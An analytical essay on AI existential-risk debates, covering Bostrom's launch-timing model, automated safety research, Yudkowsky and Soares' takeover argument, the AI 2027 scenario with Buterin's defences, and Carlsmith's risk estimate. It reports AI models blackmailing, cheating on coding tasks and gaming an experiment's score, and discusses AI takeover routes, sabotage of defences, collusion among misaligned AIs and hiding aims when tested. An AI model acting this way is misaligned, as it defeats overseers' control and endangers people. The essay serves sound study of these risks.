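*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, launching now increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

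If waiting makes the launch safer, the wait that gives people the most years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, it gives these results:

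| Yearly cut in the launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Long waits make sense only when safety work is fast enough to be worth waiting for, but too slow to finish soon.

The second row is alarming, since it means launching with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk is this high because the model counts only people alive now, who face a 2.5 per cent yearly risk of dying anyway. Someone who wanted humanity to survive would replace the 2.5 per cent with the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1 per cent and a successful launch would end it, the same formula gives a wait of about 38 years and a launch risk of 0.9 per cent.

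A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that almost no reader would realise how much the conclusion depends on this choice. Someone replied in the paper's defence that its title states the restriction and that governments usually consider an even narrower group, giving little weight to people in other countries. That describes governments fairly, but the paper's result is still not an estimate of extinction risk. Bostrom had planned to analyse that risk separately and set it aside.

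This also explains why Bostrom appears to have changed his mind. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his 2014 book, he judged the state risk of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which counts against hurrying. But he also noted in the book that concern for people alive today favours speed.

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before developers can build a superintelligence from any pause between building and launching it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. In these models, the best plan is often to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before launch, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in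 the present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to military projects or less careful countries. The advice to move quickly also depends on someone being able to pause later. Bostrom puts the leading developers' advantage at a few months, so a company that paused alone might soon lose its lead.

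### Does safety research keep pace?

The speed of safety work is an assumption in all of these models. If AI speeds up safety research as much as *capabilities research* (the work of making AI more powerful), AI becomes dangerous sooner, with the same amount of safety work done. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 10 units of capabilities research, and making it safe takes 10 units of safety research. If researchers complete 2 units of capabilities research and 1 unit of safety research a year, AI becomes dangerous after five years, with half the safety work done. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, it becomes dangerous after six months, still with half the safety work done.

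Speeding up safety and capabilities research equally therefore leaves any shortfall in safety work in place. It also gives governments six months instead of five years to pass laws, and AI may not speed up lawmaking much. To finish in time, safety research would have to become 20 times faster while capabilities research became only ten times faster. But the example supports Bostrom's idea of a late pause, because at the faster speed researchers could complete the missing safety work in six months instead of the five years it would take at today's speed.

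Experiments in 2026 showed that AI can do some kinds of safety research very well. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic set a problem in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But gentic.news reports that the winning method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet, a model Anthropic sells. The copies of Claude also found unexpected ways to cheat on the score.

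A second experiment was more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude agents trained models to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas many times, while each human had up to eight hours to develop one idea. But the ability to run many trials easily is also an advantage of AI.

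Both experiments used problems that a computer could score. Capabilities research has many such problems, since developers can usually measure whether a model has become better at coding or mathematics. Measuring whether a very capable AI is hiding its aims is much harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but wrong evidence of safety without intending to deceive, because systems with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss a flaw 20 per cent of the time will all miss it 0.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but possibly as much as 20 per cent of the time if they share a blind spot.

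Some people argue that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because safety researchers need frontier models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scored published safety papers and found that the share that depended on frontier models fell from 6.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.9 per cent in 2025. Most of this work could therefore have been done without them. The share was higher among the most cited papers, at 7.3 per cent, and more capable models often made the research easier even when it didn't depend on them.

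To test whether AI helps both kinds of research equally, researchers could give similar teams a mixture of safety and capabilities problems, let half the teams use AI, and compare how many problems they solved. They would need to check the safety results on models and tests the teams hadn't seen, or the comparison would count successes like the one that disappeared on Claude Sonnet. They would also need to know how many people and how much computing power companies give to each kind of research. If a company has 900 people working on capabilities and 100 on safety, an equal speed-up per person adds nine times as much capabilities work as safety work.

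## Must a prediction of AI takeover say how it would happen?

Calculations about whether to hurry or delay superintelligence start from a probability that it would kill everyone, usually without describing how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people can predict an outcome without knowing the steps. His essay *Belief in Intelligence* considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player can't predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that are wins for him. This prediction has content because a draw or a loss would show it was wrong.

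In the essay's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, because the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the roads. So predicting a result without predicting the steps requires knowing the agent's goal, how skilled it is and how well it understands its surroundings.

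Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares apply this reasoning to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers using anything like today's methods will produce AI with aims very different from human ones, and that once it is much more capable than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims. They can't predict its method, just as a beginner can't predict how a chess program will win. To illustrate the possibilities, one of the book's three parts tells a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and the online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions the book answers, such as how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. But their conclusion isn't meant to depend on any particular story.

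### What chess provides that the world may not

The chess argument works best when one side is much stronger. Chess players have ratings, and a player's expected score against an opponent rated d points higher is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1,100, calculates a chance of about 1 in 500 of beating a master and 1 in 24,000 of beating Magnus Carlsen, though the formula is crude for gaps this large. By the same formula, a typical grandmaster would score about 29 per cent against Carlsen, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, and Carlsen would score under 2 per cent against the program Stockfish 14. The prediction that the stronger player will win is therefore nearly certain for the amateur's game but much less certain for the grandmaster's, and nobody has a comparable rating for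 a future AI against humanity.

Chess ratings also come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would start out owning the armies, power stations and laboratories. A large enough head start beats any amount of skill. For example, a beginner who has learned the technique can win with a king and queen against a lone king, however good the opponent is.

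Outnumbering an opponent may not help much by itself. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers a bet that the program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, conferring over one move a day, won one. That seems a safe bet, but the grandmasters could beat AlphaZero by switching it off if the rules of chess allowed it.

An AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything, either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish sometimes evaluates a drawn position as winning because it has more pieces. Yet it easily beats every human. Weaknesses like this matter only if the opponent can steer the game towards them.

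Greater intelligence also helps only where better decisions can change the outcome. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not beat a competent human. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, one person argued that the real world is so much more complex than chess that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replied that the world is also much less predictable. Even a very intelligent forecaster will struggle to predict the weather a year ahead, so intelligence might help on average over a long time without deciding a particular struggle for control. This is a good objection to long, rigid plans, but it is less convincing against an AI that can watch what happens and adjust.

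Finally, opponents in chess always want opposite things. The argument that a superintelligence would get what it wants doesn't show that people would die, because it also implies that a superintelligence that wanted to protect people would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument about what AI will want, and much of the criticism of their book concerns that argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of premises the book doesn't fully explain, and Kraus (2025) called his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

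### Testing the theory on weaker AI

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the most direct objection. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and write that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the AI that already exists, not for evidence from a superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They say Yudkowsky and Soares don't have such a theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

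Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the AI until it behaved that way. Barnett and his co-authors answer that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison the office, but without specific evidence nobody should think so.

How strongly good behaviour counts against the theory depends on how likely that behaviour would be if the theory were true. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50 per cent chance, and thinks a safe AI would behave well in a given test 99 per cent of the time. If an AI with dangerous aims would behave well 95 per cent of the time, because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, then good behaviour lowers the theory's probability only to 49 per cent. If it would behave well only 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls to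 17 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares assume something like the first case, while Barnett and his co-authors assume something like the second.

In the first case, misbehaviour would be much stronger evidence, because it would be five times as likely from a dangerous AI as from a safe one (5 per cent against 1 per cent). It would raise the theory's probability from 50 to 83 per cent. So Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly discount good behaviour while taking bad behaviour seriously. They list incidents such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail, another cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". But Barnett and colleagues deny that these incidents are any more likely if AI has alien aims. People also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so an AI that learned from human writing might do the same without alien aims.

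They seem to be right, but that isn't very reassuring. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish aims would also be dangerous. To be dangerous, the aims have to conflict with other people's survival, but they don't have to be strange.

Barnett and his co-authors also criticise the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every number in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like an upbringing, which predicts a person's values fairly well. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. A commenter replied that developers make these adjustments through a simple scoring rule, chosen partly by trial and error, and that such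 a rule would easily fit into DNA. Being able to change every number gives developers precise control only if they know what each change will do.

Another commenter rejected the demand for empirical evidence, writing that "Logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools." The commenter argued that if a person can work out how an AI could deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about later models even if current ones can't yet do it. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the setting as artificial.

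This is logically correct. An engineer can know that a bridge will collapse under a load nobody has put on it. But the engineer's confidence comes from a theory of steel that people have tested thousands of times on smaller loads, which is close to what Barnett and his co-authors are asking for. A structural argument can be sound before anyone has direct evidence for its conclusion, but its premises still need support. So far, the argument that AI might hide its aims is a good reason for concern but a much weaker reason for the near-certainty in the book's title.

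A theory's past successes are weak evidence for it unless rival theories predicted something different. Some people credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing that AI would exploit flaws in the way developers score it. A commenter traced the problem to a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Researchers of all opinions already knew about this problem, so finding more examples of it now can't show whose theory is better.

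### Is there a sharp break between before and after?

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why experience with weaker AI might not be enough. Before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, engineers can make mistakes and correct them. Afterwards, one serious mistake is fatal, so methods developed in the first period have to work in the second without a real test.

Barnett and his co-authors say the book assumes this break without showing that it exists. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which, like Microsoft, it can resist control in some ways but can't conquer the world. If people used genetic engineering to raise human intelligence over several generations, they could watch for problems and adjust long before the enhanced humans could overpower everyone else. Language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went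 wrong and fixed it.

The LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* shows that gradual progress doesn't fully answer the argument. It quotes the book's online resources, which compare the problem to testing whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator. If you first made Bob the pretend dictator of a town, the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour wouldn't reveal what he would do with a real army. Promoting him slowly wouldn't remove the difference between lacking the power to take over and having it.

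An alignment researcher in the discussion replied that Bob would hold many real jobs along the way, first as an intern, then as a manager, then perhaps as mayor. For the failure to come as a surprise, every version of Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures, and that if disaster came, they would have missed many chances to prevent it.

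Others answered that people already see such failures and only patch them one at a time. One said that an AI might attempt a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of success because it expected a stronger AI to replace it. A failed attempt would warn people and let them improve their monitoring, but the next AI, with a 95 per cent chance, would still be in a new situation. If it succeeded, people could not improve their monitoring again.

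Barnett and his co-authors are right that people can learn from intermediate stages, but the book's argument could still hold if AI became powerful gradually. It depends on AI that can take over behaving differently from AI that can't. Researchers can partly test how differently by trying to convince an AI that it has a real opportunity to take over and seeing what it does, though a capable AI might realise that it is being tested.

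### Defences in the AI 2027 scenario

The book's conclusion isn't supposed to depend on its story, but *AI 2027* gives dates and names the actors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published it in April 2025 as their best guess about the next few years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, to build superhuman AI. In the worse of two endings, OpenBrain wrongly believes its AI is aligned, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up running the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

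Most critics of *AI 2027* attacked its timeline. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects slower progress but accepted the timeline for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. The cyberattack models of December 2025 also held defences fixed, but *AI 2027* does so in a world where defenders could have far better technology.

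Buterin then went through the weapons the AI might use. Against an airborne disease, he would combine better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light (which cut transmission by a factor of 4), tests that tell people within hours that they are infected (a factor of 3) and a general boost to the immune system (a factor of 1.5). Together, these cut transmission by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even a disease that contagious would cause at most one new case for each old one, and an outbreak would stop growing. Machines that read the genetic material in the air could also detect a disease that spreads without symptoms.

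This estimate is optimistic. Buterin expects the defences together to reduce transmission 10- to 20-fold, and with a 10-fold reduction each measles case would still infect between 1.2 and 1.8 people. The full effect also requires equipment in most buildings, and an AI could design its disease to get around the defences. Buterin concedes that the defences wouldn't stop insect-sized killer drones.

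Buterin is similarly hopeful about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has AI that finds software flaws, developers can fix their code before releasing it. Computer security may eventually reach that point, but in 2026 maintainers were repairing flaws far more slowly than AI found them. To protect people from a brilliantly persuasive AI, he would give them a slightly weaker one that works for them and warns them about manipulation. Politicians, officials and programmers need this most, and many of them already consult several AIs.

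Buterin calls extinction by each of these routes "far from a slam-dunk", a weaker claim than that people would win. Even imperfect defences might deter an attack. Suppose an AI expects to get 90 per cent of what it wants by staying peaceful, all of it if it attacks and succeeds, and nothing if it attacks and fails. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. An AI that expects people to shut it down next month has much less to lose, so a lower chance of success could be enough.

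Buterin says his defences would work only if local authorities control physical security and aren't puppets of the leading AI. That AI also mustn't be able to hack them all at once, or control information so completely that nobody prepares. His critics cared more about these conditions than about the filters and lamps.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an annotated copy of the essay, agreeing that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. But he thought Buterin had left out who would make the defences. If the best AIs are all *misaligned* (they have aims their developers didn't intend), people will be asking those AIs to design the filters, secure the software and detect manipulation. By then OpenBrain would have bought, absorbed or ruined its competitors, so nobody else could build an AI adviser good enough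 to see through OpenBrain's AI.

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could speed up its own development, asked whether AI could avoid building good defences without arousing suspicion. He suggested that staff who wanted to survive could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas, ask human experts for 50 more, and become suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent one. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could work conspicuously on many useful projects and neglect only the few that threatened its plans. He said outsiders can already think of reforms that would limit the power of OpenAI's leaders, but the company's failure to adopt them hasn't convinced everyone that it has bad intentions.

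Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought this comparison was too pessimistic. He argued that a few campaigners can't force OpenAI to change, but the American government and most of civil society acting together could, and a company's whole staff has that kind of power over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted the point. He had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI and only a few worried employees. Their disagreement had shifted from whether defence works to whether OpenBrain's leaders would distrust their AI enough to check its work.

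Kokotajlo also pointed out that surviving an attack isn't the same as keeping control. France could protect its electricity grid and computer networks perfectly and still face a robot army built by the American and Chinese economies. Buterin's answer would be to prevent any single AI from controlling that army. Finnveden thought governments might well buy military AI from several companies, but worried that all of it could be misaligned.

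### Is a six-month lead decisive?

Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI of similar ability could prepare defences against any particular attack, including a biological one. But he feared that it could not overcome a six-month lead, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the friendly AI had missed or sabotage its work. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He doubted that any of them would, because the extra work of making AI safe would probably set a careful company back by more than three months.

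Davidson replied that both a takeover and the defences against it require physical construction, which takes years, so six months "seems fine". That depends on how long each side needs. Suppose the leading AI needs 36 months to build enough factories and drones to win, and a rival that starts six months later needs 24 months to build defences. The defences are ready in month 30, with six months to spare. If both sides need 24 months, the defences are six months late. If the leading AI can attack after three months using existing laboratories and networks, even a rival that started on the same day would be too late.

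In *AI 2027*, roughly two and a half years pass between OpenBrain's decision to trust its AI and the attack, which is long enough to make Davidson's reply reasonable. But slow construction helps only if someone is building defences, and Kokotajlo expects nobody independent to be left to do so. Davidson concluded that Buterin's argument is a reason to oppose merging all AI development into a single project. If only one company solves alignment, the world is much safer with that company still around when the others fail.

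### Would misaligned AIs work together?

Having several developers close to the lead helps less if their AIs cooperate against people. Finnveden expected misaligned superintelligences to be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan faced the same objection in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He expects people to build up defences against successive versions of AI, and expects defence to win. If he is wrong, he expects clear warning signs.

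A commenter on Buterin's essay suggested that one AI might prefer a deal with people to joining a takeover. Three AIs that took over together might each get a third of the world's future resources, while people could offer one of them 80 per cent for helping to stop the other two. If both plans were equally likely to succeed and the AIs were sure to keep their word to each other, the deal with people would be better as long as the AI saw at least a 42 per cent chance of getting its promised share (a third divided by 0.8). Davidson thought people might have an advantage here because they can use courts and laws to make promises they intend to keep, while AIs plotting a takeover would be breaking the rules and relying on one another's word.

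Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal once the AI no longer needed them. Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would credibly offer an AI most future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. He added that giving so much away would itself be a large loss, but agreed that an AI with modest wants might accept far less. So the disagreement came to depend on how much an AI would want, and the chess argument also requires an assumption about that.

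### Does the method matter at all?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski thought that Buterin's criticism of each weapon missed the point, because a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can imagine. Showing that one plan might fail therefore doesn't show that people are safe. This is the same reasoning as in the chess argument, where a beginner who has prepared for one opening shouldn't expect to beat Kasparov.

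The chess analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refuting the biological attack in *AI 2027* refutes AI takeover, but Buterin's proposals address more than that attack. Secure software and separate control of police and armies would each block many different plans. Unlike chess players, who can't change the board before the game, people can decide now how much an AI will be able to reach. Buterin describes the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else as something people can adjust. Demski's better objection is the one Kokotajlo made, that AIs allied with one another could fail to produce the crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. He doubted that even hundreds of AI companies would solve this, because they would train their AIs on similar data by similar methods.

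Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time even without sabotage. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of their delusions. The example shows that defence doesn't automatically keep up with harm. But companies had little reason to prepare for that problem because they hadn't noticed it, and they would have a much stronger reason to prepare for one that could kill them.

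### Writing a rival scenario

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative to *AI 2027*, with one page on the defences people could start building now, one on where events first depart from the original, and up to three on how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over, ending in about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would find this difficult. For example, someone would have to build the AI advisers that protect politicians from manipulation, but in the scenario nobody has the skill until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI may already be undermining anyone who tries. Kokotajlo later made a similar request to Davidson.

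This is a useful test because a scenario needs dates and actors. "People will have defensive AI" sounds plausible until the writer has to name the company that makes it and explain why that company is still in business. The test applies equally to *AI 2027*. Its weak point is a world with cures for ageing but hardly any protection against disease, and Buterin could find it because the scenario specified both. To defend the scenario, Kokotajlo had to add that the leading companies absorb their competitors in 2028, which the published version hadn't described.

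A coherent scenario may still be unlikely, and each added detail is another thing that can fail to happen. Failing to write a scenario is also only weak evidence against the outcome. An AI might win in a way that nobody had imagined, and someone might build a successful defence even if Buterin couldn't describe one in five pages.

The details turned some of the disagreement into things people can observe without knowing which weapon an AI would choose. Analysts can track how many months separate the leading developers and whether they are merging. Governments know whether they buy their military and police AI from one company or several. Employees know whether anyone outside the AI's control checks its work on defence.

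More detail about filters or drones could not settle whether the first superintelligences would be misaligned, a question Buterin chose not to address. It also could not show how much a lead in intelligence would help against an opponent with more factories and soldiers, since nobody has seen such a contest.

Buterin and Kokotajlo still agreed about much of what to do. Both worry about a world that relies on one dominant AI being aligned, and both think it is becoming riskier to treat open models as simply bad. Kokotajlo objected to only one of Buterin's recommendations, that societies should mostly "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves. He pointed out that governments deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thought weaker AIs could perhaps be misaligned without disaster, but the most powerful ones could not.

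## Does spelling out more steps make an argument more reliable?

The dates and actors that Kokotajlo wanted in a rival scenario give critics something to check, but they also make it less likely to come true as written. A *conjunctive argument* is one whose conclusion needs every one of its steps to hold, so the conclusion can't be more probable than the least probable step. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is:

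P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

P(B | A) means the probability of B if A is true. If a would-be attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting the materials for a weapon, a 50 per cent chance of making it once they have them, and an 80 per cent chance of releasing it once they have made it, the chance of all three is 12 per cent. That chance couldn't exceed 30 per cent even if the last two steps were certain.

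People break this rule when a vivid story makes them forget to multiply the probabilities of its steps. They can also make the opposite error and underestimate the overall probability by multiplying many estimates that are each too low.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

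The psychologists gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case some students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Still, 57 per cent rated the narrower description as likelier. When a further group was asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent chose the narrower one, which could never have a better chance of winning. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake.

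People probably judged how well each description fitted Linda, and adding feminism improved the fit. When the experimenters left out her history and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

Adding a plausible cause to a forecast can make it seem more likely, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Their estimates averaged 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations, and their average was 0.47 per cent. People find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and that easier judgment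 raises their estimate.

No forecaster saw both versions, though, so nobody contradicted themselves. The lower estimate may even have been the less accurate one, if the first group hadn't thought of an invasion as a way for relations to collapse. *AI 2027* could similarly give a reader good reason to raise their estimate of AI takeover by describing a route they had overlooked. But takeover by that route, with a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, is still less likely than takeover overall.

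Stories also make careful plans look safer than they are. A plan with 20 steps that each work 97 per cent of the time succeeds only 54 per cent of the time, but it sounds reliable because each step is likely to work.

### Six hurdles for a candidate

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2 per cent. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave Trump 74 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* that his site had "basically got the Republican race wrong".

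Yudkowsky used this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to name the opposite of the error people make in the Linda problem. A sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities together. Five stages at 90 per cent each give 59 per cent, and five at 80 per cent give about 33 per cent. For a ten-stage argument to reach 90 per cent, the stages must average about 99 per cent, and most people would feel overconfident writing that down ten times.

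Yudkowsky also thinks people estimate later stages without fully supposing that the earlier ones went well. This is hard to do because each success is evidence about the stages that follow, just as a gang that gets through one stage of an attack is more likely to have a strong AI. Suppose a candidate faces six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each one, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Using the average of 50 per cent for every stage gives a 1.6 per cent chance of passing all six, but the right answer is about 27 per cent. After four successes the candidate is almost certainly strong, so the chance of passing the last two is about 81 per cent. NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* similarly criticises Silver for treating the nomination like six coin tosses in a row.

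Another mistake is to count an optional stage as a required one. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates in the fifth stage.

One surprising win doesn't show that 2 per cent was a foolish estimate in August 2015, and Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable. If Silver was right about the first four stages and the markets about the last two, the probability was 4.6 per cent. The clearer error was to think that a candidate who had already won or done well in Iowa, New Hampshire and later contests would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

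### Is multiplication to blame?

The multiplication rule for probabilities holds for any events, however closely related, so a wrong answer must come from the inputs. People may have treated an optional step as required, or estimated the probability of a later step without assuming the earlier ones were true. Yudkowsky, who writes that he has never reasoned in stages like this, therefore goes too far in advising others not to.

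The essay's other target was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps, as a footnote had explained. He also saw only one main route to revival, so he had no important alternatives to add. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had passed a threshold he set in advance, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

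Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen a run of surprising successes. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained why this matters for cryonics. If everything had gone well for a frozen person until the technology for revival was needed, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also pay for research on revival.

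Businesses use the same method to predict sales. If 10 per cent of a website's visitors open a product page, 20 per cent of those put the product in a basket, and half of those pay, then 1 per cent of visitors buy. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the final figure. He also thinks that going through the steps protects against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a job will take, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke their predictions into stages all the time.

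This is a fair defence of the method, but a shop can measure each of its percentages on thousands of visitors, and nobody can do that for AI takeover. Neither side has counted how often the method succeeds and fails on questions without such data.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to apply it to AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely AI was to take power from people and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power would let it do.

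| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of it seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
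| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage problem and tried to guard against it. A shorter version of his argument, with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, also gave about 5 per cent. This is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew the longer version's result. He also treated that result as a lower bound, since AI could take power without all six premises being true, but he would have added only a percentage point or two for this. With low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

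Writing out the steps makes the estimate easy to update. AI agents that plan and act were already carrying out cyberattacks in 2026, though they didn't have all the abilities Carlsmith had in mind. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four gets 9.9 per cent. But those four probabilities should probably change too. Carlsmith was hopeful about the third premise partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and if such AI arrives early, most of those years are lost.

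### Must everything go wrong, or everything go right?

Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent was far too low, partly because of the form of the argument. In his view, people who try to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50 per cent, so the estimate from an argument with n steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

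Soares assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent to the premises of the three-premise version, or 77 per cent overall. He then tried the six-premise version and got 69 per cent. Although he was on guard against the fallacy, doubling the number of steps lowered his overall estimate by eight points, which he took as a sign that his later estimates were too low.

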